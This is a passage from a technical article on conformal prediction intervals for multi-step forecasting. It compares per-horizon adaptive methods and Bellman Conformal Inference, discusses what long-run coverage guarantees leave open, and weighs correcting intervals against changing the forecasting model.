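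### Two other ways to use feedback

Hallberg Szabadváry's method is simpler than AcMCP. It keeps a separate working miss rate for each horizon, and the forecaster can choose a different target and step size for each. In an example using hourly electricity demand, 90% intervals averaged 0.54 wide one hour ahead and 1.71 wide five hours ahead. Lowering the nominal level to 70% at five hours made those intervals 41% narrower. The same change narrows an interval by 37% if errors are normally distributed, so nearly all of the narrowing comes from the lower nominal level.

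*Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts of several steps to improve the interval for the next one. The forecaster takes the model's intervals for the next three steps and chooses the nominal levels that minimise their total width plus a penalty for expected excess misses. The penalty rises after a miss and falls after a hit. If it passes a limit, the forecaster issues an infinite interval, which secures the long-run guarantee. Otherwise, the forecaster issues only the first of the three intervals and plans again at the next step, so the method gives no corrected interval for step 15.

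Yang and colleagues found that their method produced shorter intervals than adaptive conformal inference for stock returns and Google searches, where the original intervals were poorly calibrated. Adaptive conformal inference produced shorter intervals for stock volatility, where the original intervals were already nearly calibrated. Planning seven to nine steps ahead instead of three shortened the intervals only slightly and raised the share of infinite intervals from under 1% to as much as 6% on some data.

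### What a long-run guarantee leaves open

A long-run guarantee limits the total number of misses but not when they happen. Suppose a series changes abruptly while the working miss rate is 20% and the step size γ is 0.005. Each miss lowers the rate by 0.4 percentage points, so there can be 50 misses in a row before the interval becomes infinite. For forecasts 15 steps ahead, intervals already issued can add about 14 more. Over 5,000 forecasts, these misses would lower average coverage by little more than one percentage point. Raising γ to 0.05 would reduce the initial 50 misses to five, but the interval's width would change much more from one forecast to the next.

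Feedback can't help immediately after a break, because the first h outcomes all belong to intervals that the forecaster issued before the break. This delay is short for hourly electricity demand, but a forecaster who issues intervals for fertility 15 years ahead must wait 15 years for the first feedback.

A coverage guarantee that averages over many series doesn't ensure coverage for any single one. Wang and Hyndman describe a method for recurrent networks that treats whole series, rather than successive errors, as exchangeable. Under such a guarantee, 80% intervals for 100 countries could contain every outcome in 80 countries and none in the other 20.

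Coverage can also depend on current conditions. Wang and Hyndman warn that their electricity intervals may fail during extreme heat or high demand, when a shortage would be most costly, even if average coverage is satisfactory. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage under every condition from a finite record unless its intervals are infinitely wide on average. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) therefore aims for conditional coverage only as the record grows, and assumes the process is stationary. Its regions are meant to contain the whole future path, which the horizon-by-horizon methods above don't guarantee.

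The guarantees don't limit the intervals' width either, so a forecaster should report the interval score and the share of infinite or capped intervals along with coverage.

### Correcting the intervals or changing the forecaster

Correcting the intervals can't add information that the forecast lacks. In one test, Lee and Scholtes forecast an AR(1) series with a slope of 0.85 as if it were a random walk. With unlimited past errors, the corrected 80% intervals would have exactly 80% coverage ten steps ahead, but they would be 29% wider than those from the correct model. They would contain 90% of outcomes when the forecast starts at the series' mean and only 51% when it starts two standard deviations above, whereas the correct model's intervals would contain 80% in both cases.

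Correction is still the less demanding option in most cases. Relabelling needs only a set of past forecasts with known outcomes, and it works on models that the forecaster can't retrain. Intervals from past errors take more computation if the forecaster refits the model at every origin, which is rarely practical for a large network. Online methods need little computation, but they do need a steady supply of outcomes. All of these methods correct each horizon separately or apply one map to every horizon, so they don't produce sample paths for totals over several steps.

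Changing the forecasting method can correct errors that differ between horizons or situations. A network can learn a width for each horizon, as NeuralTFR does, but the training data must include enough outcomes at the longest horizon. Predicting in longer blocks feeds predictions back fewer times, but usually requires a new model or more training. Sampling trajectories can use an existing model but takes many more runs. None of these changes guarantees calibration, so a forecaster may still want to correct the resulting intervals.

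Using both approaches requires separate data for training, correction and testing. A 60-step record holds only four non-overlapping 15-step forecasts, so using two for correction and two for testing would leave nothing for training.
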